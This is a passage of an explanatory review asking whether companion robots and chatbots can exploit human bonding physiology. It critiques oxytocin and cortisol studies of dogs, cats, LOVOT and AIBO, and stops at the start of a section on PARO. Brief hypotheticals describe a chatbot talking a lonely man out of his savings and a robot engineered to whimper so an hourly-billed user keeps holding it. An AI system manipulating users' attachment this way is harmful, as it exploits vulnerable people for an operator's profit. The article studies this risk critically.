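# Can AI systems exploit human bonding physiology? The evidence from robots and chatbots

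## Human bonding in the body, and what it would mean to exploit it

Human bonding means forming close, lasting ties, such as those between parents and children, partners or friends. It involves the body as well as the emotions. Hormone levels shift during contact, the heart and skin react to a familiar face or a touch, and separation causes distress. Other people trigger these reactions, and pets do to some degree. Social robots and companion chatbots now offer some of the same cues. A social robot is built to interact with people through movement, touch, gaze or speech. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company presents, or that people use, as a friend, partner or confidant.

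The firms behind such products often earn more when people use them more. This has raised the worry that a machine could activate the physiology of bonding, and that its operator could then use the bond against the person who feels it. Much of the argument relies on one hormone, oxytocin, which is harder to measure and interpret than many people assume.

### Oxytocin, cortisol and attachment

Oxytocin is a chain of nine amino acids that acts as both a hormone and a signal within the brain. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, makes it. *Validation of two immunoassays for oxytocin measurements in human saliva* describes how some of it then reaches other brain areas and some enters the blood, which carries it to the rest of the body. There it helps drive birth and nursing. Oxytocin also influences several brain areas, including the amygdala. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner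 Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) describes the amygdala as central to the circuits for fear and social understanding.

The evidence linking oxytocin to bonding comes largely from animals. *Exploring women's oxytocin responses to interactions with their pet cats* (Johnson et al., 2021) cites findings that female rats given extra oxytocin groom pups more, while rats whose brains cannot take it up avoid their own newborns. In wild chimpanzees, oxytocin in urine rises after grooming, and more so when the two animals are close companions, whether or not they are kin. Findings like these gave oxytocin its popular name, the "love hormone".

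The name is misleading, because many things besides love raise oxytocin. Wirobski, Crockford and colleagues (2024), in *Oxytocin and cortisol concentrations in urine and saliva*, cite earlier work in which running, sexual self-stimulation and a standard laboratory stress test each raised it in the saliva of healthy adults. In the stress test, people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of expressionless judges. Oxytocin can also accompany wariness. Research on conflict between groups has linked it to loyalty towards one's own group and defensiveness towards the other, and in one experiment with the social robots PARO and Pepper it rose with distrust. One possible explanation for these findings is that oxytocin makes social signals matter more, whether they indicate comfort or danger.

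A rise in oxytocin that looks like a sign of affection may therefore be a response to stress instead. Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, found that an oxytocin nasal spray made Japanese dog breeds gaze at their owners for longer while two strangers were in the room. In a commentary, Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018) pointed out that the strangers made the situation more stressful for the dogs, and asked whether oxytocin during mutual gazing reflects reward or "stress bonding", in which an animal turns to a protector when threatened.

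Cortisol is the better-known stress hormone. The hypothalamus signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release cortisol into the blood. Cortisol responds to psychological strain and hard exercise, but it also follows a daily rhythm, so careful researchers test everyone at the same hours. The response can be slow to appear. In the running study by Wirobski and colleagues, urinary cortisol rose only in the group that ran for an hour, and only in the sample taken 90 minutes after the start. Salivary cortisol did not rise significantly in either group. A flat cortisol reading after a short, pleasant session with a robot or a dog is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

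Both hormones loosely track affectionate contact in daily life. In *Affectionate touch and diurnal oxytocin levels*, Schneider et al. collected repeated saliva samples over two days from nearly 250 people in Germany during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had affectionate touch had lower cortisol, and a person's oxytocin was higher at moments when they reported more intense touch. The researchers found no sign that touch affected stress through oxytocin. Because the study was observational, they also couldn't tell whether touch calms people or calm people seek touch.

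Attachment, in psychology, is a lasting bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular other, takes comfort from them and is distressed by separation. A small child in an unfamiliar room explores and plays more when its mother is there, using her as a "secure base". If something frightens the child, it goes to her as a "safe haven", and a kind stranger cannot fully replace her. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth turned these observations into a test, the Strange Situation, which other researchers later adapted for dogs. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite experiments in which dogs played more and solved more problems with their owner present than with a stranger, and showed fewer signs of stress when threatened if their owner was there.

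Those experiments concern the dog's attachment to its owner. The owner's feeling for the dog may be closer to caregiving, the parent's side of the parent–child bond, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. A machine could be designed to evoke either attachment or caregiving. A robot that seems to need looking after invites caregiving, while a chatbot that answers at any hour offers something like a safe haven. Hormone levels can't establish whether attachment exists in either case. Researchers have to look at whether the person prefers this partner to others, takes comfort from it and misses it.

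### Measuring oxytocin in saliva and urine

Sampling the fluid around the brain requires a needle in the spine, so studies of cuddling and conversation rely on peripheral oxytocin, the hormone in saliva, urine or blood. It is uncertain how well this reflects oxytocin in the brain. Some studies in rats, voles and people have found that the two rise together, while others in guinea pigs, monkeys and people have found no association. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which blood and brain levels correlated after researchers had administered oxytocin but not at rest. Peripheral readings may therefore detect large rises in brain oxytocin but miss small ones, and fifteen minutes with a pet is more likely to produce a small rise.

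The chemical test for oxytocin can also introduce errors. Laboratories usually measure the hormone by immunoassay. In the common competitive design, a technician adds a known amount of labelled oxytocin and an antibody that binds oxytocin. The labelled oxytocin competes with the hormone in the sample for places on the antibody, so less label binds when the sample contains more hormone. The technician then compares the result with samples of known concentration to work out how much oxytocin is present. A radioimmunoassay uses a radioactive label, while an ELISA, the cheaper kit that many laboratories buy, uses an enzyme that produces a measurable signal. Either can give an inaccurate result if the antibody also binds fragments of oxytocin or similar molecules, or if other substances in the sample interfere. Extraction, a chemical clean-up before the assay, removes much of that material.

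Many researchers skipped extraction. The review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* singles out a much-cited study of pregnant women that reported about 300 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of oxytocin per millilitre of plasma, roughly a hundred times what others generally measure in humans. The study used an ELISA without the extraction that the manufacturer recommended. The review examined 20 leading papers on oxytocin measurement, and ten had the same problem. Skipping extraction also affects saliva measurements. In a peer review published alongside the study by Schneider et al., the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick noted that one widely used ELISA kit generally gives less than 10 picograms per millilitre in extracted saliva and up to 200 in unextracted saliva.

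The inflated figures don't seem to be too high by a constant factor, so a measured rise may not reflect a real one. Extracted and unextracted plasma values correlate only weakly, and *Advances in human oxytocin measurement* reports that different techniques often show little or no correlation with one another. In *Oxytocin measurements in saliva*, López-Arjona, Botía and colleagues (2023) attribute the large discrepancies between laboratories to the lack of an agreed procedure. *Inhibitory control and stress biomarkers in response to social media stimuli* (2026) warns that salivary oxytocin remains methodologically debated. Storage may also affect the results. When Marshall-Pescini's group re-analysed the same frozen urine after one, three and five and a half months, the values had shifted in no consistent pattern.

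Saliva and urine also cover different stretches of time. Saliva gives something close to a snapshot; in the running study, salivary oxytocin was up after ten minutes of exercise and peaked after thirty. Urine accumulates from the last time the person emptied their bladder, so it averages over an hour or more and may include whatever happened before the experiment. It also varies with how much the person has drunk. Laboratories correct for this using the urine's specific gravity, its density relative to water:

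corrected value = measured value × ((G − 1) / (g − 1))^z

Here G is the average specific gravity across the study population and g is the specific gravity of the sample. The conventional formula sets z at 1. Gnanadesikan, King and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Human-Animal Interaction on Salivary and Urinary Oxytocin*, found that the corrected values then still depended on how dilute the urine was, and that the best value of z for their human samples was 0.26. Earlier studies that used the conventional correction may therefore include some noise from how much fluid participants drank.

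Among the 40 people whose samples Wirobski and colleagues analysed, those whose oxytocin rose more in saliva after running also had a larger rise in urine, but absolute levels in the two fluids were unrelated. In the children whom Gnanadesikan and colleagues tested with dogs, neither the levels nor the changes correlated. A strong physical stimulus probably causes a change large enough to detect despite measurement noise, while a mild social one does not.

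So a single oxytocin measurement means little, and comparing measurements from different laboratories means even less. The useful measure is a change within the same person, in the same fluid and on the same assay, compared with a control session that involves similar activity. Such a change shows that something about the session affected the hormone level, but not whether the cause was affection, touch, exertion or nerves. A fall is no easier to interpret, since people who arrive tense from the journey may start with high levels that drop as they settle down. If the level doesn't change, the method may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small effect.

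### The dog as precedent

Dogs are the best-studied non-humans that engage human bonding. *Pet Face* recounts a study in which women in a brain scanner looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both sets of pictures activated regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation, but the child's face also activated other reward regions that the dog's did not. MacLean and Hare (2015) put the idea more strongly in the title of their paper, *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, which commented on experiments by Miho Nagasawa, of Azabu University in Japan, and her colleagues.

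Nagasawa's group published the first of these, *Dog's gaze at its owner increases owner's urinary oxytocin during social interaction*, in 2009. Owners spent 30 minutes with their dogs as usual, and in a control session they were told not to look at the dog directly. The researchers used radioimmunoassay to measure oxytocin in urine collected just before and 20 minutes after each session. They sorted the 55 owners statistically into two groups. The long-gaze owners, whose dogs looked at them more, also reported closer relationships with their dogs. These owners had higher oxytocin than the short-gaze owners after the normal session, but not after the control session. Within the long-gaze group, oxytocin rose more in owners whose dogs had started more exchanges by gazing at them.

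That long-gaze group had only 13 people. In the larger group, gaze and oxytocin were unrelated, as the animal behaviourist Patricia McConnell noted in a blog post on the study. Long-gaze owners also already felt closer to their dogs, so the gaze may have been more a sign of a strong bond than the cause of a hormonal response. The no-looking session is slight evidence that gaze was the cause, since forbidding eye contact removed the difference between the groups, but it must also have made the half-hour stranger and less affectionate.

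In 2015 the same group reported in *Science* what they called an oxytocin–gaze loop. Owners sat with their dogs for 30 minutes and could look back or nuzzle but not romp. Susan Milius reported in Science News that nine of the 28 dogs shared long gazes with their owners; Marshall-Pescini and colleagues give the figure as eight of 30. In these pairs oxytocin rose in both dog and owner, and it at least doubled in the dogs. Hand-reared wolves did not gaze at their owners for long, and oxytocin rose in neither the wolves nor the owners. In a second experiment the researchers gave dogs oxytocin or salt water through the nose and put them in a room with their owner and two strangers. Female dogs given oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin then rose. This experiment is more persuasive than the first because the researchers changed the dogs' behaviour themselves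 and then saw a response in the owners. From the two experiments they inferred that gaze raises oxytocin, that oxytocin prolongs gaze, and that dogs acquired this loop during domestication.

The claim about domestication has not held up well. In a commentary on *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex mattered more than the animal's species. Oxytocin rose in women who owned either dogs or wolves, and stayed level or fell in men. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but 55 per cent of the wolf owners. The sex difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the difference between dog and wolf owners was far from significant (p = 0.66).

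Nagasawa's group had also inferred that dog and wolf owners differ because gaze significantly predicted oxytocin only in dog owners. That inference requires a direct test of the difference, and when Kekecs and colleagues ran one, the result was not significant. They calculated that a study with only 11 wolves would miss a link as strong as the one in dogs 71 per cent of the time. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a similar gap in a leading paper on mothers and infants, whose abstract reports a rise in oxytocin in the more affectionate mothers and none in the less affectionate, without any test of the difference between them. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) later concluded that life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release.

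Whether a dog's attention raises oxytocin in its owner matters much more to the question of machines than the wolves do, and the evidence for it is mixed too. Studies that measure oxytocin in blood seem to support the effect somewhat more than studies that measure it in urine. In a 2009 blood study, eight of ten women had higher oxytocin after contact with their dog, but none of the ten men did.

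Marshall-Pescini and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They brought 20 women and their dogs to a laboratory in Vienna on several days. In different sessions, each woman spent about 15 minutes cuddling her own dog, cuddling a dog she knew only slightly, stroking a furry toy dog, or stroking her own dog with an artificial hand while facing away in dark glasses and saying nothing. The researchers used the toy and the artificial hand to separate the feel of stroking from the social contact. They collected urine samples before each session and about an hour afterward.

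Neither the session nor the kind of partner had a significant effect on oxytocin in the women or in the dogs. Oxytocin rose by more than a tenth in 13 of the 20 women after cuddling their own dog, ten after cuddling the other dog, 14 after using the artificial hand, and 12 of 19 after stroking the toy. How attached a woman said she was to her dog did not predict her response. The study's weaknesses are its use of an ELISA, samples stored for about four months on average, and estimates too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. But a researcher who had run only the own-dog session, and had reported the 13 women whose oxytocin rose, could have concluded that cuddling one's own dog raises oxytocin.

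A study of cats found a similar result. Johnson et al. asked 30 women in Las Vegas to come home after at least four hours away and either spend 15 minutes with their cat or read a local history book. Average salivary oxytocin rose from 18.7 to 19.4 picograms per millilitre with the cat and fell from 19.8 to 18.2 with the book, but the two changes did not differ significantly. Oxytocin rose in 17 women after the cat and in 15 after the book. Within the cat sessions, women who petted their cat more had larger rises, and so did women whose cats came to them (a correlation of 0.56). Contact that the woman started was not linked to larger rises. However, Johnson et al. tested 16 behaviours this way, and with that many tests at the usual significance threshold, one or two could appear significant by chance.

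Gnanadesikan and colleagues tested 55 children aged eight to ten on three visits. Each child played with the family dog on one visit, with a calm, unfamiliar Labrador on another, and alone with toys on a third. Salivary oxytocin fell in all three conditions, with a median drop over the first 15 minutes of 8 per cent with the child's own dog, 12 per cent with the Labrador and 14 per cent alone. Salivary oxytocin differed significantly between the own-dog visit and solitary play, by about a third of a standard deviation, but not between the visits with the two dogs. Urinary oxytocin barely changed in any condition. Children who spent more time face to face with their own dog had higher salivary oxytocin output, but not higher urinary oxytocin.

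The researchers take these results as support for the view that contact with dogs stimulates oxytocin release in children. They may be right, if the dog partly offset a decline that would have happened anyway. But that would be far from a surge, and the children responded similarly to an unfamiliar dog, which suggests that any effect did not depend on an existing bond. The family dogs' salivary oxytocin rose, and their cortisol fell markedly.

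*Bonded Green Exercise*, a 2026 framework for walking with dogs, still presents a popular version of the loop as a settled mechanism that builds trust and lowers cortisol in both species. People plainly bond with dogs, and experiments show that some owners' oxytocin rises during some kinds of contact, but no rise appears reliably across people, body fluids and laboratories. The more suggestive results concern attention that the animal initiates, as when a dog starts an exchange of looks or a cat walks over. If that pattern is real, it is directly relevant to robots, because engineers can program them to approach people and look up at them, as the makers of companion robots such as LOVOT and AIBO have done.

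### Four steps from a cue to exploitation

"Hijack" suggests that somebody is being robbed. None of the studies of pets measured whether owners come off worse, and most owners would laugh at the idea. To say that a machine exploits human bonding, in a sense that ought to worry anyone, four things have to be true together:

1. A cue from the system changes the user's body.
2. The change belongs to bonding, and not merely to exertion, novelty, stress or the feel of something soft.
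3. The bond changes what the user does.
4. The operator gains from that behaviour while the user loses.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. A hormone or heart-rate measurement with a proper control can establish the first. The second takes more, such as a stronger response to this partner than to an equally pleasant substitute, comfort from it under stress, or distress when it is gone. The third requires comparing how people behave with and without the bond, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance assignment lets researchers attribute later differences to the condition. The fourth depends partly on who receives the money, data or hours, and on what the user gives up in savings, sleep or other company. Exploitation requires both that someone benefits and that the user is harmed, so a company that profits from a product that leaves its customers better off has not exploited them,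 and a product that harms its users without benefiting anyone is not exploitative either.

A system that fails at the first step can still do harm. A chatbot could talk a lonely man out of his savings without changing his oxytocin levels at all. The four steps test only whether the harm occurs through the physiology of human bonding.

An invented case shows how a system can act on the physiology of bonding without exploiting anybody. A hospital lends Ana, who is recovering from a hip operation, a small warm robot that turns its head towards her when she strokes it. Her cortisol falls when she holds it, but not when a nurse secretly swaps it for an identical one she hasn't used before. She asks for her own robot at night and frets while it charges. The cue has changed her body, and the change looks like part of a bond. She also does her walking exercises more willingly, because she can take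 the robot along in the basket of her walking frame. The hospital paid a flat price, keeps no recordings and has no reason to want her to hold the robot longer than she likes. She goes home two days early, which frees a bed and does her no harm. If the maker instead billed Ana by the hour, and the robot whimpered whenever she put it down, her saliva readings could be exactly the same.

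## LOVOT and AIBO: oxytocin in people who live or play with companion robots

LOVOT is a wheeled robot about 43 centimetres tall that the Tokyo company GROOVE X launched in 2019. It is as warm as human skin and follows people with a camera. It moves its arms as if asking for a hug, closes its eyes when someone strokes its stomach, and makes seal-like noises instead of talking. AIBO, from Sony, is a robot dog with a smooth shell that plays fetch, learns commands and adapts to the people around it. Researchers have measured oxytocin in women who live with LOVOT and in women who met AIBO three times a week for a month. The LOVOT owners had twice as much oxytocin as women without the robot, and AIBO did worse than a real dog, but both results are weaker than they sound.

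### LOVOT owners and non-owners

*Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* (Imamura, Gozu et al., 2023) compared 24 women who had lived with a LOVOT for more than two months to 23 women who had no experience of one. The researchers chose this robot because it can meet a person's gaze, which the Japanese dog studies had linked to oxytocin. Both groups were in their mid-thirties on average, and all the women were in the same phase of the menstrual cycle, since oxytocin varies over the cycle.

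Each woman collected urine on waking on three days around the test, and the average oxytocin level in these samples served as her resting level. On the test day she emptied her bladder on arrival, waited an hour, gave a urine sample and then spent 15 minutes with a LOVOT in a room furnished like a home. Owners brought their own robot, and the researchers supplied one for the other women. The session was short because people in a preliminary study had grown bored by 20 minutes. The researchers collected saliva for cortisol testing 30 minutes after the session and urine 90 minutes after it.

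| Measure | Owners | Non-owners | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning oxytocin (pg/mL creatinine) | 2289 | 1051 | p < 0.0001 |
| Oxytocin before and after contact | 1972, then 2078 | 937, then 1003 | p < 0.0001 both times |
| Cortisol before and after contact (μg/dL) | 0.20, then 0.11 | 0.16, then 0.13 | not significant either time |
| Average change in cortisol | −37.5% | −17.1% | p < 0.05 |
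| Time spent hugging the robot | 39.8 seconds | 5.2 seconds | p < 0.001 |
| Time spent stroking the robot | 358 seconds | 348 seconds | p = 0.86 |
| Dependent attachment score | 12.1 | 10.1 | p = 0.04 |
| Loneliness score | 41.1 | 35.4 | p = 0.09 |

Creatinine, in the first row, is a waste product that laboratories use to correct for how dilute the urine is.

Contact did not significantly raise oxytocin in either group, though Imamura and colleagues had predicted that it would in owners, as contact with dogs had seemed to do. But the owners' level was about double the non-owners' on waking, before the session and after it.

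A standardised gap gives a better sense of the size of this difference. It divides the difference between the group averages by the typical spread within the groups. The morning readings had standard deviations of 527 among owners and 186 among non-owners, which combine as follows:

pooled standard deviation = √[(23 × 527² + 22 × 186²) / 45] ≈ 399

standardised gap = (2289 − 1051) / 399 ≈ 3.1

If the readings in each group follow a bell curve, an owner picked at random would have more oxytocin in their urine than a non-owner picked at random about 99 times in 100. In Gnanadesikan's study of children, the family dog made a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. That study measured the response to one session, while the robot study compared resting levels, but a gap of 3.1 standard deviations is still extraordinary for a household robot and is a reason to look hard for other causes.

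The cortisol result is more modest and easier to believe. Cortisol fell in both groups, and in an additional test, non-owners' cortisol fell after 15 minutes with the robot but not after 15 minutes without it. This is reasonable evidence that contact with LOVOT changes the body, the first of the four steps to exploitation. It doesn't show that bonding caused the change, because the women in the additional test had no history with the robot, and any pleasant diversion might have relaxed them as much. The owners' larger fall may mean little, because they started somewhat higher and finished at about the same level as everyone else, and they had no session without the robot for comparison.

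The owners behaved more affectionately than the non-owners. They hugged the robot for nearly eight times as long and imitated its movements about nine times per session, compared with three for the non-owners. But both groups stroked it for about six minutes, and the owners did not talk to it significantly more. The owners also scored higher on dependent attachment, the part of a pet questionnaire that measures extreme closeness to and reliance on an animal.

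The owners were no less lonely than the non-owners, and if anything lonelier. They also reported more mental fatigue, and more anxiety before the session. Imamura and colleagues suggest that the anxiety may have come from waiting apart from their robots, which would fit the definition of attachment. But the owners were still more anxious than the non-owners after 15 minutes with the robot, so they may have been more anxious people to begin with. They also scored five points higher on trait anxiety, the tendency to be anxious in general, although that difference just missed significance (p = 0.058).

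### What else could double the oxytocin

Nobody measured the owners' oxytocin before they bought their robots. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the robots raised the women's oxytocin or appealed to women whose oxytocin was already high. The two groups may also have differed in other ways that affect oxytocin. The published comparison covers mood, loneliness, attachment and personality, but not whether the women lived with partners, children or pets.

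If living with LOVOT raised oxytocin, women who had spent more time with it would probably have higher levels. Imamura and colleagues found no significant correlation between an owner's resting oxytocin and either how long she had interacted with her robot or how she behaved towards it. With only 24 owners, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but an effect large enough to double oxytocin ought to produce some correlation.

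Stress is another possible explanation, since it can also raise oxytocin and the owners were the more anxious and tired group. Imamura and colleagues argue against it because cortisol fell during the session while oxytocin stayed level. But a change over a quarter of an hour does little to explain why the owners' oxytocin was high on three separate mornings.

The laboratory work could also have produced a gap between the groups. The three people who coded the videos did not know which group each woman belonged to, but the paper doesn't state whether this was also true of the outside company that analysed the urine, or whether the company assayed samples from both groups together. If it analysed the groups in separate batches, or if one group's urine spent longer in the freezer, one group's results could all have shifted in the same direction. The ratio between the groups would then be similar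 at each time point, which is what the researchers found. A real, stable difference would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of a laboratory error, but the possibility still needs to be ruled out.

There is also a small discrepancy in the non-owners' reported ages. The paper gives their age as 36 ± 8 years, while Shiseido's press release, *資生堂、コンパニオンロボットとの共同生活を送る人はオキシトシン値が高いことを発見* (2023), gives a range of 30 to 39. If the 8 is a standard deviation, as is usual, both cannot be right, because the ages of 23 people within that range could not vary that much. The error may be trivial, but it would be useful to know which description is correct because the study depends on how well the two groups match.

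The authors worked for Shiseido, a cosmetics company, for GROOVE X, and for Jichi Medical University and Azabu University in Japan. One of them, Kaname Hayashi, is the chief executive of GROOVE X, according to Have Good Holiday's *LOVOT Collaborates with Six ISETAN MiRROR Stores Nationwide!* (2026), a notice about a shop promotion. Shiseido had earlier reported that oxytocin made in the skin helps the skin renew itself, and it hoped to develop beauty products and services based on contact with robots. GROOVE X now uses the findings to sell the robot. It tells customers on the LOVOT website that people who live with the robot have more of "the bonding hormone", although it correctly describes the study as observational earlier on the same page.

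The website also advertises the share of contracts that remain active after about three years, so the company has an interest in bonds that last. That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong or mean that owners lose anything. But the result is large and the manufacturer helped to run the study, so researchers with no financial interest in the robot need to repeat it.

### A month with a dog and a month with AIBO

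Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, avoided self-selection by giving the same people both kinds of companion. Nineteen female students at Auburn University in Alabama each spent a month with a Labrador the university had bred for scent detection and a month with an AIBO, in random order. In this crossover design, each student served as her own comparison.

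Each student had 12 sessions with each partner, three a week, in which she petted it, played with it and gave it commands. To give the robot a fair chance, the researchers let each student choose her AIBO's name, gender, eye colour and collar, and cleared its memory before the first meeting so that it would develop through its time with her.

The students gave urine samples before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions with each partner, always in the late afternoon. Klumpe and colleagues subtracted the oxytocin level before each of these sessions from the level after it, which removes stable differences between people, including the kind that might explain the LOVOT result. The laboratory also extracted the urine before the assay, a step many oxytocin researchers have skipped. But the paper describes no correction for dilution, so a student who drank a lot of water before or during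 a session could have appeared to lose oxytocin.

The main finding was an interaction between time and partner (p = 0.002), meaning that the difference between dog and robot changed over the month. From the first session to the last, the change per session tended to become more positive with the dog and more negative with AIBO. Averaged over the month, the two partners did not differ significantly.

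Klumpe and colleagues then compared the partners at each stage. The difference was not significant at the first session (p = 0.416), when it slightly favoured AIBO, or at the sixth (p = 0.231). At the twelfth it favoured the dog but fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.064). The degrees of freedom for these tests imply that only eight or nine students, fewer than half of those who took part, had usable readings for both partners. With so few people, a real difference can easily go undetected, and a couple of odd readings can create a false pattern.

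Two further results make the interaction harder to interpret. First, it varied with openness to experience, a personality trait, but the correlation between openness and oxytocin did not differ significantly between dog and robot. Second, students who met AIBO first had smaller oxytocin changes with both the dog and the robot, although a simpler test did not confirm this. This could be because the first month influenced the second, a common problem in crossover designs, but 19 participants are too few to tell.

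Klumpe and colleagues write in their abstract that the oxytocin "level change increased during interactions with dogs but decreased with AIBOs", and in their discussion that oxytocin itself rose with dogs and fell with AIBO. Their tests support only a difference between the partners in the trend over the month. They report no test of whether oxytocin rose during a session with a dog, or fell during a session with a robot, by more than chance would produce. On their measure, a trend from a large fall in oxytocin to a small one would also count as an "increase".

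The evidence on attachment has a similar gap. At the end of each month, the students filled in an adapted questionnaire about attachment to pets. They scored the dog about one standard deviation higher than AIBO (d = 1.02, p = 0.002), a large difference. However, the effect of partner was not significant in the fuller statistical model, which also accounted for the order of partners and openness. The researchers attributed this to the small sample, and they may well be right. The abstract reports the stronger attachment to dogs but not the non-significant result.

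These students were unlikely to prefer the robot. All but one had owned a dog, the questionnaire was adapted from a scale for pet owners, and the sessions consisted of things that dogs do well. When the researchers asked whether a nice companion robot could be as good as a companion dog, 79 per cent of the answers were no. One student objected that with a robot "the human is mainly controlling" it.

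Lonely people in care homes may respond differently. *Trends and Effectiveness of ICT Interventions for the Elderly to Reduce Loneliness*, a review, describes an older trial in which 38 such residents had an AIBO, a live dog or neither. Residents became attached to both the robot and the dog, and loneliness did not differ significantly between the AIBO and dog groups.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

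Klumpe and colleagues designed their study partly in response to the LOVOT results. They suspected that the owners' apparent bond might reflect mere exposure, the tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar. People grow fond of a mug or a route to work this way without being attached to it the way a child is attached to its mother. A woman who has lived with a LOVOT for months will probably pick it up with less hesitation than someone who has just watched a video about how it works.

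Mere exposure explains the hugging well, and perhaps some of the questionnaire scores, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the oxytocin. It is a theory about liking, and there is no obvious reason why familiarity with an object should double the resting level of a hormone. Self-selection or a sampling fault would more easily explain the difference.

In the AIBO study, each student had the same number of sessions with the dog and the robot, so the amount of exposure can't explain a difference between the two. But the study didn't include an equally familiar partner that showed no social behaviour, such as an AIBO that stayed switched off. Any attachment the students felt towards the robot could therefore have been just familiarity.

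Attachment is to a particular partner, and neither study tested whether people were attached to a particular robot. The LOVOT owners met only their own robots and the non-owners met only an unfamiliar one, so the owners might have hugged any LOVOT just as long. Giving some owners an identical robot in the same clothes would help to test this. Separating owners from their robots would also help, but the researchers would need to take away another familiar possession for comparison, because people showed signs of stress when separated from their mobile phones in research that Imamura and colleagues cite.

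The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because one compared resting levels between different people and the other followed changes in the same people during sessions. A woman could have high oxytocin every morning and still show no response to 15 minutes with her robot. The studies roughly agree on the response to a session. Contact with LOVOT did not raise oxytocin significantly, and Klumpe and colleagues did not demonstrate a rise with AIBO.

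### Before and after getting a robot

Imamura and colleagues recommended a trial that follows the same people from before they receive a LOVOT until at least six months afterwards. No such trial with hormone measurements seems to have been published. The closest study involved seriously ill people in a Tokyo hospital.

Yamada, Akahane and colleagues (2024), in *Robot therapy aids mental health in patients with hematological malignancy*, studied 21 patients having stem cell transplants for blood cancers. These patients spend weeks in protective isolation, where a live dog would be an infection risk. The researchers randomly assigned 11 to have an AIBO in the unit and 10 to go without. Average oxytocin in blood serum rose from 388 picograms per millilitre at admission to 468 at discharge in the AIBO group, and fell from 402 to 344 in the control group. The groups differed significantly at discharge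 (p = 0.008). Chromogranin A, a protein in saliva that rises with mental stress, fell by more than half in the AIBO group and did not fall in the control group.

Random assignment and a baseline measurement make this a better test than the LOVOT comparison of whether a robot changes oxytocin, but several things weaken the result. The patients had been through intensive chemotherapy, in some cases with radiation that reached the brain, and all received steroids, which interfere with cortisol. Seven of the 11 patients with AIBO were women, compared with three of the ten without it. The robot also improved communication between patients and ward staff and encouraged some patients to exercise in bed, so other people and physical activity may have contributed to the change.

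The oxytocin values are suspiciously high. They exceed even those in the study of pregnant women that skipped extraction, and Yamada and colleagues do not mention extraction either. Even if the readings are accurate, oxytocin rose by about a fifth with AIBO, much less than the twofold difference between LOVOT owners and non-owners. The researchers also did not measure whether the patients had bonded with the robot. Scores on a depression questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups.

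Most other trials that follow people before and after they receive a robot have measured mood or loneliness instead of oxytocin. In *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (2026), researchers lent LOVOTs to care workers in a part of Japan struck by an earthquake and floods in 2024. The workers had the robot for two weeks, went without it for two, had it for two more and then went without it again. Among the 49 workers in the analysis, the median well-being score was 60 out of 100 at the start and after every phase. However, these were busy people sharing a robot at a staff station, which is very different from having one at home.

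Results have been more positive among older people and children, but the studies often lacked a comparison group. Temasek Foundation helped to fund a Singapore study of LOVOT and, in a 2026 press release, describes gains among 105 older people and 66 children with high support needs over 12 weeks with the robot. The release doesn't mention a comparison group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a LOVOT pilot in which 15 single older adults became less lonely over time, but this pilot also had no comparison group.

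Psychiatric News' *Robotic pets may improve positive affect in community dwelling older adults* reports a trial with a control group. Half of 50 older people received a robotic cat or dog immediately, and the rest received theirs four weeks later. Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 in those with a pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 in those still waiting. The ratings came from caregivers, who presumably knew who had a robot.

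*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* draws on a well-controlled randomised trial in which lonely older people in and around Tokyo had a small talking robot at home for four weeks. A human operator was involved in the robot's conversations, so any comfort may have come partly from the operator.

A trial registered in 2025 could separate some of these influences. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)*, researchers plan to compare three groups of older adults in long-term care. One group spends time with a LOVOT that moves around and starts interactions, another with a LOVOT that sits still and responds only to touch, and the third has no robot. Both robots are the same model, and residents could become equally used to either. If the active one reduced loneliness more, familiarity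 alone would not explain it, and the robot's behaviour would be the likely reason. The trial's stated questions concern loneliness, depression, mood and quality of life. Morning urine samples from all three groups, before and after, would also show whether living with the robot raises oxytocin.

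## PARO and Pepper: oxytocin falling with comfort and rising with distrust

In two experiments, oxytocin changed in the opposite direction from what we would expect if it simply signaled affection for a robot. Young adults in Israel felt happier and had less pain while stroking a robot seal, but their oxytocin fell. Men at Drexel University in Philadelphia trusted a humanoid robot less once it began interrupting them and talking nonsense, and their oxytocin rose. Stress would explain both results better than affection, although neither team measured cortisol to check.

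### Stroking a robot seal during heat pain

PARO is a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal and designed to calm patients. It has touch sensors across its body, moves its tail and blinks when stroked, and seeks eye contact. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020) tested whether stroking the robot would relieve pain, as holding a partner's hand does.

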